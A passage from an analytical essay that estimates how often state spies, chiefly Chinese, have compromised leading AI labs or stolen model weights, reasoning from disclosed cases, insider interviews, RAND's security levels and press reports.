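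If Chinese spies compromised each of the six companies at least once in five years, at least 6 of the 30 firm-years contain a compromise. The compromise rate is then at least 20%, and one disclosed case implies a visibility rate of at most 17%. A visibility rate that low is easy to believe, so the claim is compatible with the public record. The claim would also be compatible with no disclosed cases, so the record cannot confirm it.

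The claim about weights is easier to test, though only in its most extreme form. If states had stolen weights from every company every year and 10% of those firm-years became public, the chance of finding no confirmed case in 30 firm-years would be only 4%. If 3% became public, the chance would be 40%. So either the thefts were less frequent than that or they were very well hidden. The insiders did not say that every lab lost its weights every year. If only two of the companies did, the chance of finding no confirmed case would be 35% even if 10% of those firm-years became public.

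The interviews are hard to weigh because insiders who contact outside investigators are likely to be the most worried ones, and several people repeating the same rumour can look like several sources. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did. The joke reflects what staff believed, but they may have had no evidence of an intrusion. "Penetrated" can also mean that a spy has recruited an employee, which would not count as an intrusion here. The public incidents that Harris and Harris cite in support include phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, which the company said it had blocked, and Ding's thefts.

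TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the study as hawkish in tone, though the study doesn't argue for or against a national superintelligence project. The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone AI's earlier assessment did not represent the US government's views.

Other experts have estimated how easily a state could break in, not whether one has. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Its five security levels are now a common yardstick. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which should keep out criminal groups but not skilled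 state hackers. Faisal writes that Anthropic disputed the findings because RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. Rosen agreed with the low rating, and Anthropic concedes the main point about state attackers in its own risk report.

This is a higher standard than some earlier critics thought the labs could meet. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* said the labs could barely defend themselves against amateurs using ready-made tools. Amateurs now have better tools. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI.

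Judgements about vulnerability can produce a compromise rate if the analyst adds an assumption about how often states try:

**compromise rate = chance that a capable state tries in a given year × chance that it succeeds**

The security company Recorded Future (2025) is almost certain that China will keep using economic espionage as it competes with the United States over AI. That supports a high chance of an attempt against the industry, but a state with limited staff may not attack all six companies every year. If the chance of an attempt is 80% and the chance of success is 50%, both invented numbers, the compromise rate is 40% and the implied visibility rate is about 8%. If those chances are instead 40% and 20%, the compromise rate is 8% and the implied visibility rate is about 42%. The experts' statements fit the first pair better, but nobody has published evidence that would rule out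 the second.

The most specific claim of a hidden case concerns Google. A former senior intelligence official told Harris and Harris about non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research, and university students there had wide access to it. The official did not say whether the research came from hackers or employees. If hackers took it between 2022 and 2026, the public count misses at least one firm-year in which Google was compromised.
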